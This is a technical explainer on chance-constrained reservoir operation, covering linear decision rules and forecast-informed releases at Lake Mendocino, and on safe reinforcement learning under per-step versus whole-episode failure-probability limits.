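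The true limit is much higher. An alternative rule releases 90 units every season if there is enough water, and spills whatever does not fit. If inflows are independent and the reservoir starts full, a standard bound for random walks shows that this rule delivers the full 90 units in at least 92% of seasons with a capacity of 51.3 units, and in at least 99% with 93.1 units. The linear rule guarantees only 74.4 and 53.5 units for the same two capacities. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the linear rule, because the alternative fills the reservoir and spills in about half of all seasons, which would violate the 90% limit on overflow. It is fair for a water-supply reservoir where spilling does no harm.

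The smallest reservoir that meets a set of limits under linear rules can be no smaller than the smallest one under all rules, because the search over all rules includes the linear ones. The design is conservative in that it costs more than necessary. Operators who later make better decisions than the linear rule will have spare capacity and should fail less often than the plan allows. The stated reliability does not include this margin, which depends on how badly the linear rule performs at a particular site.

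### Tests on the Gunpowder River

Houck and Datta (1981), in *Performance Evaluation of a Stochastic Optimization Model for Reservoir Design and Management*, measured the margin for a hypothetical reservoir on the Gunpowder River in Maryland. They compared the original model with a more flexible one that has several linear rules for each season, with the previous season's flow determining which rule applies. With two flow classes, for instance, the operator subtracts one constant after a season of above-median flow and another after a season of below-median flow, and so can save some water from wet periods.

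The flexible model also averages reliability over the flow classes. A rule that meets the minimum release in 98% of cases after wet seasons and 82% after dry ones satisfies a 90% limit, since each class occurs half the time. The optimisation can therefore concentrate failures where meeting the minimum release would require the most storage.

Houck and Datta set a reliability of 90% for each of the three requirements and used each model to find the smallest reservoir that would meet them. They then simulated the reservoir's operation over 80 years of historical flows, assuming that the operator followed the rules without exercising judgment whenever there was enough water. In the table, volumes are in millions of cubic metres, and a storage failure is a season in which the reservoir was full or below its minimum.

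| Seasons per year | Rules per season | Minimum release per season | Capacity | Release failures | Storage failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 96.2 | 264.6 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 96.2 | 192.0 | 8.0% | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 46.9 | 166.7 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 46.9 | 148.5 | 11.2% | 12.2% | 23.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 26.5 | 133.2 | 6.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 26.5 | 123.6 | 7.5% | 6.8% | 14.3% |

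If a design uses its full allowance on three requirements, each with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the failure rates should total about 30%. With two seasons, the single-rule model required a reservoir 38% larger than the flexible model's, and its failure rates totalled only 16%. The flexible model's total was closer to 30% but exceeded it. Houck and Datta attributed such discrepancies partly to the length of the simulation and partly to a simplification in the optimisation that lets the calculated storage rise above the top of the dam. Both totals fell slightly in longer simulations with artificial flows.

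They judged the flexible model superior because it needed less capacity and its failures matched the specification more closely. That standard makes sense for a designer who has to pay for concrete, but someone who depends on the reservoir might prefer a 16% failure rate to a 34% one, since only the 34% rate exceeds the specified limit. The cruder rule's inefficiency had provided an unplanned safety margin, which the better optimisation removed. The same could happen when a learning algorithm searches a very large class of policies for the highest reward that an estimated limit permits.

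The length of a season also made a large difference to the required capacity. Two seasons with a minimum release of 96.2 and four with a minimum of 46.9 guarantee nearly the same amount of water in a year. The single-rule model required 264.6 million cubic metres of capacity with two seasons and 166.7 million, over a third less, with four. The rule holds back each season's inflow until the next, so the reservoir needs room for the variation in six months of flow when there are two seasons and in three months of flow when there are four.

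Higher reliability required much more capacity under the flexible model too. With six seasons, raising each requirement from 90% to 95% increased the capacity by a third, from 123.6 to 164.9 million cubic metres. The flexible model also needed more data. Dividing an 81-year record into three flow classes leaves 27 years in each, and small changes in how Houck and Datta estimated the extreme quantiles altered the results considerably.

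### Other linear rules

Other researchers relaxed the rule. Loucks and Dorfman (1975), in *An evaluation of some linear decision rules in chance‐Constrained models*, compared several versions by optimisation and simulation. They noted that each lets planners commit to a release or storage volume well in advance and estimate its maximum probability of failure. They proposed one version that makes the release depend on the coming inflow as well as present storage. For example, if the release is storage plus the whole coming inflow minus a constant, the storage at the end of the season equals that constant. All the variation then goes into the release, so the reservoir needs no room for uncertain storage.

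Houck and Datta report that this version leads to smaller reservoirs than the original, but it assumes that the operator knows the inflow in advance. Some of the reduction in size therefore comes from better information rather than a better rule. Another version, by Gundelach and Revelle, bases the release on past as well as present storage and also reduces the required capacity.

The form of the decision rule can affect whether a project is built. *Decision Rules in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1973) illustrated this with a proposed irrigation project in Bangladesh. It compared linear rules with simpler ones that do not respond to new information and with more complicated ones made of two linear pieces. A planner who tries only one kind of rule may reject a worthwhile project because that rule performs badly.

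*A Note on Linear Decision Rules* (Nayak and Arora, 1970) relates comments that Daniel Loucks made on the original model in 1970. His first point concerned the initial storage, which the planner specifies as a fraction of capacity. The first release therefore depends on no random inflow. Every later release in the plan does, because the planner does not yet know how much water the reservoir will hold. An operator who makes a new decision each morning knows the current storage, as the planner does in the first season.

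### From seasonal plans to daily releases

Datta and Houck (1984), in *A Stochastic Optimization Model for Real-Time Operation of Reservoirs Using Uncertain Forecasts*, built a daily method on this difference. Once the operator knows the storage $s$, choosing the constant $b$ is the same as choosing the release $s - b$, so the linear rule doesn't restrict which release the operator can choose. The probability limits still become linear inequalities, but the inflow quantiles now come from a forecast.

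One method starts with a record of past forecast errors, each divided by the forecast. Suppose the forecast for the coming week is 100 units of inflow, and inflow exceeded the forecast by 30% or more in one past case in ten. The 90% quantile of inflow is then 130. If the reservoir holds 100 units and has a capacity of 170, the operator must release at least 60 during the week to keep the chance of overflow to 10%. If inflow exceeded the forecast by 60% or more in one case in a hundred, a 1% limit requires a release of at least 90. A more accurate forecasting method brings these quantiles closer to the forecast, so the operator can keep more water at the same stated risk.

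Datta and Houck applied the limits to total inflow over periods of up to 30 days, because high flows tend to occur on successive days and separate daily limits would miss this. Within the limits, their program kept storage and releases as close as possible to seasonal targets. They rejected expected values for measuring deviations from the targets because an average would need a utility function, a formula for how averse the decision-makers are to risk. They thought this would be hard or impossible to construct when several parties with conflicting interests share a reservoir. People still express an attitude to risk when they choose reliability levels, but they may find it easier to agree on these than on a formula. Simulations of a hypothetical reservoir in West Virginia showed that the method was workable.

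### Forecast-informed operation at Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, in northern California, is the first reservoir where the US Army Corps of Engineers formally adopted forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO). The Corps controls the lake's flood releases, while Sonoma Water, a local agency, controls releases from the water supply stored below the flood space. Under the old winter rule, the Corps had to keep the lake at or below 68,400 acre-feet (about 84 million cubic metres). If a storm raised it above that level, operators had to release the excess even if the forecast was dry, and the town and farms downstream might not have that water in summer.

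In 2020, Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, described a replacement that has no seasonal storage target. It uses an ensemble, a set of 61 forecasts that start from somewhat different weather scenarios and together show how uncertain the coming inflow is. Each day the operator, or a computer program, does the following:

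1. For each of the 61 forecasts, calculate the lake's storage on every day for about the next two weeks, assuming no flood release.
2. For each future day, find the share of forecasts in which storage exceeds 111,000 acre-feet.
3. Compare each share with a risk-tolerance curve, which gives the largest acceptable share for that many days ahead.
4. Where the share is too large, calculate the release that would bring it down to the acceptable level.
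5. Make the largest of these releases, within the limits of the outlet and the river downstream.

The curve permits no risk for the first five days and gradually more risk after that. If a storm is ten days away, the operator can wait for a better forecast and still have time to release water.

Suppose the tolerance for the tenth day is 10%. Six of the 61 forecasts may then exceed the threshold, because six is 9.8% of 61. If ten exceed it, the operator must release enough water to bring the seventh-highest forecast down to 111,000 acre-feet. If that forecast ends at 117,000, the lake has to release 6,000 acre-feet before the tenth day. In symbols, with present storage $s$, total release $R_h$ over the next $h$ days, tolerance $\tau_h$ and ensemble inflow quantile $Q_h$, the condition is

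$$s + Q_h(1-\tau_h) - R_h \le 111{,}000$$

This is the capacity limit of the linear decision rule, with a fresh quantile each morning.

### What the tolerance percentages mean

A tolerance of 10% does not mean the operator accepts a 10% chance of a flood. Crossing 111,000 acre-feet causes no uncontrolled release, because water reaches the emergency spillway only at 116,500. The operator also repeats the calculation daily and can respond if the threatening forecasts persist. Estimating how often the lake would spill requires simulating the whole policy.

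Delaney and colleagues therefore chose the curve by simulation, using forecasts that the weather service's current system would have made between 1985 and 2010. To get realistic candidate curves, they first simulated an operator with perfect knowledge of future inflow. For each day, they calculated the risks that the imperfect forecasts would have shown at that operator's storage level, which gave one possible curve per day. After removing duplicates, they had about a thousand curves for each set of training years.

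They scored each curve by average storage on 10 May, the end of the flood season, and by how little water flowed past a downstream point above flood level. Any spill in the simulated years reduced the score to zero. Reservoir operators had said they strongly wanted to avoid using the spillway, and the dam's designers had expected it to be used only about once in 50 years. A policy made of probability limits therefore had to pass a test that allowed no spills, though only on the floods in the record.

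The result depended heavily on one of those floods. Delaney and colleagues ran five trials, each with 16 years for choosing a curve and 10 for testing it. Three trials produced the same curve, which became the final one. In the fifth trial, the years used to choose the curve excluded the flood of February 1986, the largest in the record. The resulting curve scored well on storage, but the reservoir spilled when the curve was tested on years that included 1986. They concluded that the final curve was likely overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to the years used to choose it.

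The forecast shares were not accurate probabilities either. If they had been, actual inflow would have been equally likely to take any rank among the 61 forecasts. From December to March it ranked near the top too often, especially for forecasts up to six days ahead, so the ensemble tended to underestimate inflow. However, for the highest tenth of forecasts, four or more days ahead, a statistical test found no significant departure from accurate probabilities. This is reassuring because forecasts of this size prompt many of the flood releases. Choosing the curve by simulation also compensates for some of the bias, provided the bias stays the same.

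According to a notice about the paper from the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E, 2020), median storage on 10 May was 33% higher than under the existing rule, without marked changes in how often the river flooded downstream. The storage gain is substantial, but the flood result is limited evidence of safety because most flooding on this river comes from water that enters below the dam. Even a considerably worse rule might change the frequency of those floods very little.

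A 26-year record also contains few large storms. In *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts* (2025), Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues generate artificial forecasts that imitate the errors of real ones, so that engineers can test a policy on floods that predate the period the forecasting system can cover.

### The rule that the Corps adopted

Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, compared the existing plan with four alternatives: the full ensemble rule, two hybrids that combined it with more conventional operation, and a rule based on a single five-day forecast. They proposed one of the hybrids as the initial plan. According to *Economic Benefits of Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, the selection took into account each plan's performance on 16 measures and how easily the Corps could implement it.

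The Corps eventually proposed a simpler rule for its water control manual, which governs the dam's operation. Its notice, *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (US Army Corps of Engineers, 2025), bases the rule on the National Weather Service's five-day deterministic forecast, which gives one expected inflow rather than an ensemble. Operators may keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra water in the flood space and retain full authority over the decision. Talbot and Yeates (2026), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, report that the Corps approved the updated manual on 8 October 2025, the first of its manuals to incorporate forecast-informed operation.

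The formal rule thus limits the volume of extra water and leaves the risk to the operators' judgement. The volume is small enough to release within the forecast's range. Talbot and Yeates allow two days to release the water and one to three days for it to flow past the flood-prone town of Guerneville, so operators need a reliable warning three to five days ahead. Releasing 11,650 acre-feet in two days requires an average flow of about 2,900 cubic feet per second, below the limit of 4,000 at those lake levels. If the forecast fails completely, the storm arrives with the lake holding at most 11,650 acre-feet more than the old rule would have allowed. An ensemble rule without a storage target has no such simple limit on the extra water, because its error depends on what the forecasts missed.

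Sonoma Water still uses the ensemble method to prepare release recommendations for the Corps. Its *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* reports that the agency runs the method at least once a day in winter and spring, and more often during large storms.

The Corps tested forecast-informed operation for seven years under temporary permissions before changing the manual. The water year that ended in September 2020 was the third driest in 127 years of records, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The new approach still increased storage by 19%, or more than 11,000 acre-feet. Sonoma Water believes this water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021. It estimates the gain in the first year under the new manual at 20%, roughly the amount that 45,000 households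 use.

Sonoma Water also reports no increase in downstream flooding during the seven trial years. This is weak evidence about the floods that the dam exists to control, because a storm of the size expected once in 50 years has only about a 13% chance of occurring in any seven-year period. The trials did show that operators could repeatedly release the extra water when a storm was coming. In the 2025 water year alone, they emptied flood space five times because of forecasts.

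Before these trials, federal rules gave operators little guidance. A 2016 regulation let the Corps use forecasts to plan operations but required it to base releases on observed conditions as far as practicable. A 2024 law requires the Corps to include forecast-informed operation in updated manuals wherever practicable. Talbot and Yeates list 20 dams in California, Oregon and Washington among the sites involved, and the Corps is screening others across the country. Forecasts of heavy rain are most accurate in the West, where much of it comes from large, organised storms. They are generally less accurate in the central and southeastern states, so a dam in those states would have to keep more of its flood space empty to run the same risk.

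## Failure at one step and failure over a whole episode

Each limit in the linear decision rule applies to one season, but people who depend on a reservoir want to know whether it will fail at any time in the year. If a reservoir has a 99.9% chance of staying within its limits on each day, and the days are independent, its chance of getting through the whole year is

$$0.999^{365} \approx 0.69$$

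A daily failure rate of one in a thousand therefore means a failure in about three years out of ten.

A per-step limit, or individual chance constraint, caps the probability of failure at each step separately, while a whole-episode limit, or joint chance constraint, caps the probability of any failure during the episode. The per-step probabilities alone do not determine the whole-episode probability. If the chance of failure is 0.1% on each day of a year, the chance of at least one failure that year can be anywhere from 0.1% to 36.5%. It is 0.1% if one year in a thousand has a failure every day and the others have none, and 36.5% if no year has more than one failed day.

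### Adding up the steps

A planner who knows only the daily probabilities can still guarantee a yearly limit by adding them. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode and $p_t$ the probability that step $t$ is unsafe. The proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbf{1}\{N \ge 1\} \le N$$

$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_t p_t$$

In the first line, if the episode contains any unsafe step, the left side is 1 and $N$ is at least 1. Otherwise, both sides are zero. Taking the expected value of each side gives the second line. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, which is an ordinary expected-cost limit, therefore also limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step, whether or not the steps are independent.

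The union bound guarantees 99% safety over a year if the daily failure probabilities add up to at most 1%. If they are equal, each can be at most 0.01/365, or about 0.00274%. When days are independent, this limit is only slightly stricter than necessary, because the exact limit is about 0.00275%.

It becomes wasteful when failures cluster. Suppose every flood at a dam lasts ten days, and 1% of years have one. The dam meets a 99% yearly limit, but the expected number of flooded days is 0.1 a year, so adding the daily probabilities gives 10%. To bring the sum down to 1%, the operator would have to make floods ten times rarer, which means keeping more of the reservoir empty and having less water to sell. In general,

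$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$$

so the sum overstates the chance of failure by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in episodes that have any.

The sum does reflect the number of unsafe days, which the whole-episode probability leaves out. This number matters because a ten-day flood is usually worse than a one-day flood. Under a whole-episode limit, the episode counts as failed after the first unsafe day, and later unsafe days don't change that result. The limit therefore no longer constrains a reward-maximising policy for the rest of the year.

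### Joint limits in hydropower planning

Reservoir planners first used individual limits because a linear program can handle them. Guigues and Henrion (2016), in *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules*, explain why later work on hydropower moved to joint limits. They cite a case that van Ackooij, Henrion, Möller and Zorgati published in 2010. The best release plan under individual limits had a 90% probability of keeping the reservoir's level within bounds in each time interval, but only a 32% probability of doing so for the whole period. Eleven independent intervals at 90% would give about the same result.

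Computing a joint probability is harder because the levels at different times depend on each other. Suppose a reservoir receives an average of 100 units a month, the inflows are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 20, and the operator always releases 100. For a 90% chance of being below the flood level at the end of a given month, the reservoir needs 25.6 units of free space for the first month and 36.2 for the second, because two months of variation have accumulated by then. With these allowances, the chance of being below the flood level at the end of both months is 84.7%. If the levels were independent, it would be 81%. The actual chance is higher because a reservoir that is unusually full after one month tends to be unusually full after two.

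Two months require an integral over two variables, and a hundred intervals require an integral over a hundred variables. Guigues and Henrion describe two advances that made such problems manageable. In the early 1970s, András Prékopa used log-concave probability distributions, a class that includes the normal, to show that many joint limits define a convex set of decisions. This means any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, so if the objective is also convex, an algorithm that improves a plan step by step cannot get stuck at one that is only locally best. In the early 1990s, Alan Genz wrote efficient programs for computing multivariate normal probabilities. They can also compute how a probability changes with the plan, and can handle problems with up to a few hundred random variables.

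These methods suit a plan that fixes all releases in advance and so ignores what the operator learns later. If the operator in the example releases the first month's excess inflow during the second month, the final level depends only on the second month's inflow, and 25.6 units of free space are enough instead of 36.2. The operator can use new information by solving the problem again each month and carrying out only the first release, as Prékopa and Tamás Szántai did in the 1970s. Another approach is to optimise a whole policy beforehand. Andrieu, Henrion and Römisch did this in 2010 with policies that could take almost any shape, and found that the best ones were clearly nonlinear. The computation was practical for only three or four decision stages.

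Guigues and Henrion returned to linear rules, in which the release is a constant plus a weighted sum of past inflows, because a joint limit on such a rule reduces to a standard normal probability. But turbines have a maximum flow, and normally distributed inflow can be arbitrarily large, so a linear rule that depends on inflow will sometimes produce an impossible release. Guigues and Henrion prove that, under fairly general conditions, a linear rule always stays within fixed release limits only if it doesn't depend on inflow. They therefore cut the release off at the turbine's limits, an operation called projection.

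Guigues and Henrion illustrate the benefit with a small artificial problem in which lower scores are better. Purely linear rules score 1. Optimising a linear rule that respects the hard limits only with a certain probability, then cutting it off at those limits, gives 2/3. Optimising the cut-off rule directly gives 1/2, and the best policy of any kind scores 0. The direct method requires a lot of computation because each release may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which makes $3^T$ combinations over $T$ stages. They put the practical maximum at six or seven stages, but mention another numerical technique that might avoid the problem.

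Their hydropower model also combines several forms of limit. The turbine limits are physical, so they hold with certainty. Running out of water reduces revenue because the operator has less electricity to sell. The flood reserve has a joint probability limit because no release policy could guarantee the reserve.

### How the formulations relate in reinforcement learning

Wachi and colleagues compare seven safety constraints from the reinforcement-learning literature.

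| Quantity with a limit | How the limit must hold |
|---|---|
| Total cost of the episode | On average |
| Number of visits to unsafe states | On average |
| Any visit to an unsafe state | With a stated probability |
| Cost of each step, with a threshold for each step | On average |
| Total cost of the episode | With probability one |
| Cost of each step, with one threshold for all steps | With probability one |
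| Cost of each step, with a threshold for each step | With probability one |

Some of these constraints are special cases of others. Counting visits to unsafe states is the same as assigning a cost of 1 to each visit. A limit on total cost can become a limit on each step, if the threshold at each step is whatever remains of the budget. Wachi and colleagues conclude that the two constraints with a threshold for each step are the most general, one among constraints on averages and the other among constraints that must hold with probability one.

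A limit on the expected total cost of an episode can be converted into limits at each step only if the step thresholds depend on the policy. Suppose the expected total cost over two days must not exceed 2. One policy could incur all of that cost on the first day, and another could incur all of it on the second. Thresholds fixed in advance would have to be at least 2 on each day to permit both policies, and would then also permit a total of 4.

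The whole-episode probability limit has no exact equivalent in the table. Wachi and colleagues use the summation bound to show that a limit on expected unsafe visits is a conservative approximation: every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the probability limit, but not the reverse. This holds only without discounting, because discounting can give a failure late in the episode almost no weight.

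A designer can convert a limit on the probability of any failure during an episode exactly into a limit on expected total cost if the state also records whether a failure has already occurred. The designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step and 0 to every other step, so the expected total cost equals the probability of any failure. Even so, researchers have paid much less attention to limits on whole-episode probability. Wachi and colleagues list 22 representative works on expected total cost and four on whole-episode probability, and note that most research on the latter relies on approximations or strong assumptions. Ono and colleagues (2015), for example, replaced the whole-episode probability with the sum of the failure probabilities at each step in their work on robotic space exploration.

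### Learning under a whole-episode limit

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compare the sum with a method that limits the whole-episode probability directly. They number the states of an episode from 0 to $T$, so there are $T+1$ of them, and want all of them to be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. The version based on the sum requires the average share of safe states to be at least

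$$1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$$

The expected number of unsafe states is then at most $\delta$, so the summation bound guarantees the required safety. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the ten-day floods show. For 99% safety over 365 days, it allows an average of at most 0.01 unsafe days a year. A policy that was unsafe every day in one year out of a hundred would average 3.65 unsafe days a year, so it would fail this condition but still satisfy the whole-episode limit.

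The unnecessary strictness may cost reward. Let $\hat P$ be the best expected reward under the sum condition and $P^*$ the best under the whole-episode limit. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\hat P \le P^* \le \hat P + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the sum condition, in this case the price of a safe share. The upper bound holds because a policy that is unsafe in at most a share $\delta$ of episodes is also unsafe in at most a share $\delta$ of states on average. $P^*$ therefore cannot exceed the best reward with a safe share of $1-\delta$. Loosening the threshold that far changes it by $\delta T/(T+1)$, and the multiplier at the strict threshold is the highest price that applies along the way.

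If allowing one more expected flood day a year at a dam would earn $2 million, loosening the limit from 0.01 to 3.65 days could earn at most about $7.3 million. The true loss could be much smaller. The proof also assumes the policy class can represent every possible rule, though Chen and colleagues say a large enough neural network adds only a small error.

Learning algorithms usually improve a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to its parameters $\theta$ raise a quantity fastest. Chen and colleagues give an expression for the gradient of the safety probability, which they had first published in earlier work. The probability of an episode is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and only the latter depend on $\theta$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the unknown transition probabilities drop out:

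$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$G$ is 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. The program estimates the gradient by running an episode. If every state was safe, it makes each action it took slightly more likely. If any state was unsafe, it learns nothing about safety from that episode. This is a serious problem early in training, when safe episodes may be rare.

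A second version replaces $G$ at each step with an estimate of the probability that the rest of the episode will be safe, provided it has been safe so far. The program can then learn from the actions that preceded a failure. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of these estimates varies less from episode to episode than the sum of the original weights. Their proof leaves out the logarithmic terms, so they describe the lower variance of the gradient itself as an intuition.

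The program adjusts the weight it gives to safety as in the loop for expected cost, but does so after every episode. With a target of 95%, one unsafe episode raises the weight by 19 times as much as one safe episode lowers it, so it settles when about one episode in 20 is unsafe. Chen and colleagues prove that safety averaged over all the policies in training eventually reaches the target if the program finds a nearly optimal policy at each weight. Any single policy may still fall short, and in the experiments the program took only one improvement step at each weight.

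### Experiments with the whole-episode gradient

In a simple navigation task with five obstacles, the method settled at the 95% target over 250,000 training episodes. When Chen and colleagues instead fixed the weight on safety at various values, policies trained on the whole-episode probability earned more reward at a given level of safety than policies trained on the sum, which agrees with the theory.

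They also trained a simulated spacecraft to land without ever exceeding a set speed, and simulated robots to reach goals in Safety Gym, a set of test problems for constrained learning. The whole-episode results below use the second version of the gradient.

| Task | Measure | No limit | Limit on the sum | Whole-episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Safety | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
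| PointGoal1 | Safety | 80.59% | 89.39% | 94.30% |
| PointGoal1 | Reward | 14.79 | 5.63 | 6.76 |
| CarGoal1 | Safety | 79.88% | 89.38% | 99.06% |
| CarGoal1 | Reward | 17.65 | 7.85 | 14.62 |

On Lunar Lander, the first version of the gradient reached 93.3%, with a reward similar to that of the method with a limit on the sum. The second version's reward was close to the reward without any limit.

These results favour the whole-episode limit, but they do not test the theory's main claim, that the sum condition is safe but too strict. For a landing of a thousand steps, a 95% guarantee under this condition requires about 99.995% of steps to be safe on average. A policy that met the condition would be safe in at least 95% of episodes, but the policies trained with a limit on the sum were safe in only 89.0%. They must have had a looser threshold or failed to meet the strict one, so the comparison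 may partly reflect how well each method was tuned.

The CarGoal1 averages may also depend on a few failed runs. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies with each method, and the standard deviation of safety was 39.94 percentage points without a limit and 29.81 with a limit on the sum. Two runs at 0% safety and eight at about 99.9% would give almost exactly the average and standard deviation reported without a limit. One run at 0% and nine at about 99.3% would give those reported for the sum method. If so, the sum method worked about as well as the whole-episode method in nine runs and failed completely in one.

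### Keeping to the limit during training

A method that reaches its safety target only on average may use quite unsafe policies along the way. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restrict each update so that a policy within the limit stays close to it or inside it. Let $V$ be the failure probability minus the permitted $\delta$, so that a policy is acceptable when $V \le 0$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $V$. If $\xi_0$ is the step that would improve reward fastest, the algorithm chooses the nearest step $\xi$ that satisfies

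$$\alpha V + g^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0$$

It then changes the policy's parameters by $h\xi$, where $h$ is a step size. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how quickly the policy may approach the limit and how large a step it may take.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, and raising it by 1 would increase the reward but also add 20 percentage points to the failure probability. The limit is 5%, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, and $h$ is 0.5. If the policy now fails in 4% of episodes, the condition limits $\xi$ to at most 0.045, and the update raises the failure rate to just under 4.5%. If the policy fails in 6% of episodes, $\xi$ must be negative, and the update lowers the failure rate to about 5.4%, even though this reduces the reward.

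If $V$ and $g$ are known exactly and the steps are small enough, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it. In practice, the program has to estimate both from sample episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in a given number of updates then exceeds the limit by at most a margin that depends on the estimation errors. If the first policy violates the limit, the upper bound on the violation shrinks towards this margin by a factor of $1-\alpha h$ at each update. A designer who knows the margin can subtract it from the limit beforehand.

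The guarantee applies to each policy's failure probability, so failures still happen during training. With a 5% limit, one training episode in 20 may fail. The guarantee also requires many episodes. By the formula, keeping the sampling error in the failure probability within one percentage point over 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence, takes more than 200,000 episodes per update. The number needed for the gradient grows with the number of policy parameters.

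### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and transferred them without further training to two robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. During training, they limited a discounted sum of step costs. Unsafe states had a high cost, and safe states had a small negative cost that decreased with distance from danger. They chose this over the whole-episode limit because that limit tended to stall learning, possibly because one yes-or-no result per episode gives the program too little information.

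The humanoid learned to walk without letting its body drop below 0.67 metres or tilt too far, to squat without going below 0.4 metres, and to crawl with its body and head no higher than 0.2 metres. In simulation, the walking policy broke its limits in far fewer episodes than one trained by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) without a constraint, and eventually earned a similar reward. On squatting, the method was safer and performed better than constrained policy optimization, and it was safer than PPO with an adjustable penalty, at nearly the same performance. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well if the penalty had the right weight, but that weight varied greatly from task to task, so the method's main practical advantage was that it didn't require a search for the weight.

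The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which came straight at it. In simulation, it violated its limits less often than a drone trained using PPO with safety penalties and performed the task about as well. Larger penalties made PPO's training unstable, though Mestres and colleagues say more careful tuning might have helped. The real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The paper reports violation rates only for the simulations, so the hardware runs show that the policies transfer to real robots but not how often they fail there.

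The theory guarantees very little about these policies. Mestres and colleagues extend the summation bound to discounted costs, but they used a discount factor of 0.99, and a humanoid episode has 500 steps. With a target failure rate of 10%, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the failure probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the drone, which has 1,000 steps per episode, the bound is over 100.

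Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the runs did not meet the conditions on the number of episodes and the step size. For squatting and crawling, each update used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, the equivalent of fewer than 200 full episodes. The estimates also had biases for which no tight bounds exist, and the crawling limit changed during training. With the constants they chose, the theory would guarantee only about a 6% reduction in an initial violation over the squatting run's roughly 6,000 updates. The proofs do not explain why the simulated policies became much safer than that.

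## Limits that count how severe a failure is

A rule that leaves a city 1% short of water in one year out of ten meets a 90% reliability requirement, and so does a rule that leaves it with no water at all equally often. A probability limit does not account for how severe a failure is, whether it applies to each step or to the whole episode. Critics argued in the 1970s and 1980s that this made chance constraints a poor basis for practical decisions, and some wanted planners to put a price on failure instead.

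### The dispute over chance constraints

The main alternative was stochastic programming with recourse. Recourse is whatever people do after a limit has been broken, such as trucking in water during a drought, and the planner includes its expected cost in the objective. Suppose a town decides in spring how much water $y$ to hold back for the summer. Each unit held back loses $1,000 of hydropower revenue, and each unit of shortage costs $10,000 in trucked water. If summer demand is $D$, the expected total in thousands of dollars is

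$$y + 10\,\mathbb{E}[\max(D-y,\,0)]$$

Holding back one more unit of water costs 1 for certain and saves 10 if demand exceeds $y$. The town should therefore keep holding back more until the probability of a shortage falls to 10%. A chance constraint that allows a 10% probability of shortage gives the same decision. *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* proved in 1968 that several kinds of expected-loss problem have equivalents with probability limits.

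The two versions agree only at that price. If trucked water cost $100,000 a unit, the town should accept a shortage in only 1% of years. A planner who chooses 10% because it sounds prudent is implicitly putting a price on shortages, perhaps without knowing what that price is.

In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) based their criticism of chance constraints on the difference between mathematical and economic equivalence. They argued that a planner who replaces a recourse model with a chance-constrained one loses much of the recourse model's practical usefulness. They also found little evidence in published applications that planners used chance constraints with the necessary care, and concluded that the method was seriously deficient for modelling and of limited value for computation.

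Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced the method in 1959, argued in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that the critics had contrived a very simple example to condemn all chance-constrained programming, and had then analysed it wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this issue was tangential and did not affect their conclusions. Even if Charnes and Cooper were right about the example, the model would still include only the probability of a failure, not its cost.

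### When a forecast seems to do harm

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, showed the same gap with an example of a chance-constrained problem in which information had a negative value and perfect information was worse than partial information.

For example, suppose a severe flood reaches a dam in 5% of years, and the operator can prevent damage by lowering the lake at a cost of $20 million. The limit allows a 10% chance of flooding. Without a forecast, the chance is 5% every year, so the operator does nothing. A perfect forecast changes the chance to either zero or 100%. The operator then has to lower the lake in the 5% of years when a flood is coming, which costs an average of $1 million a year. In the model, the forecast is therefore worth minus $1 million a year.

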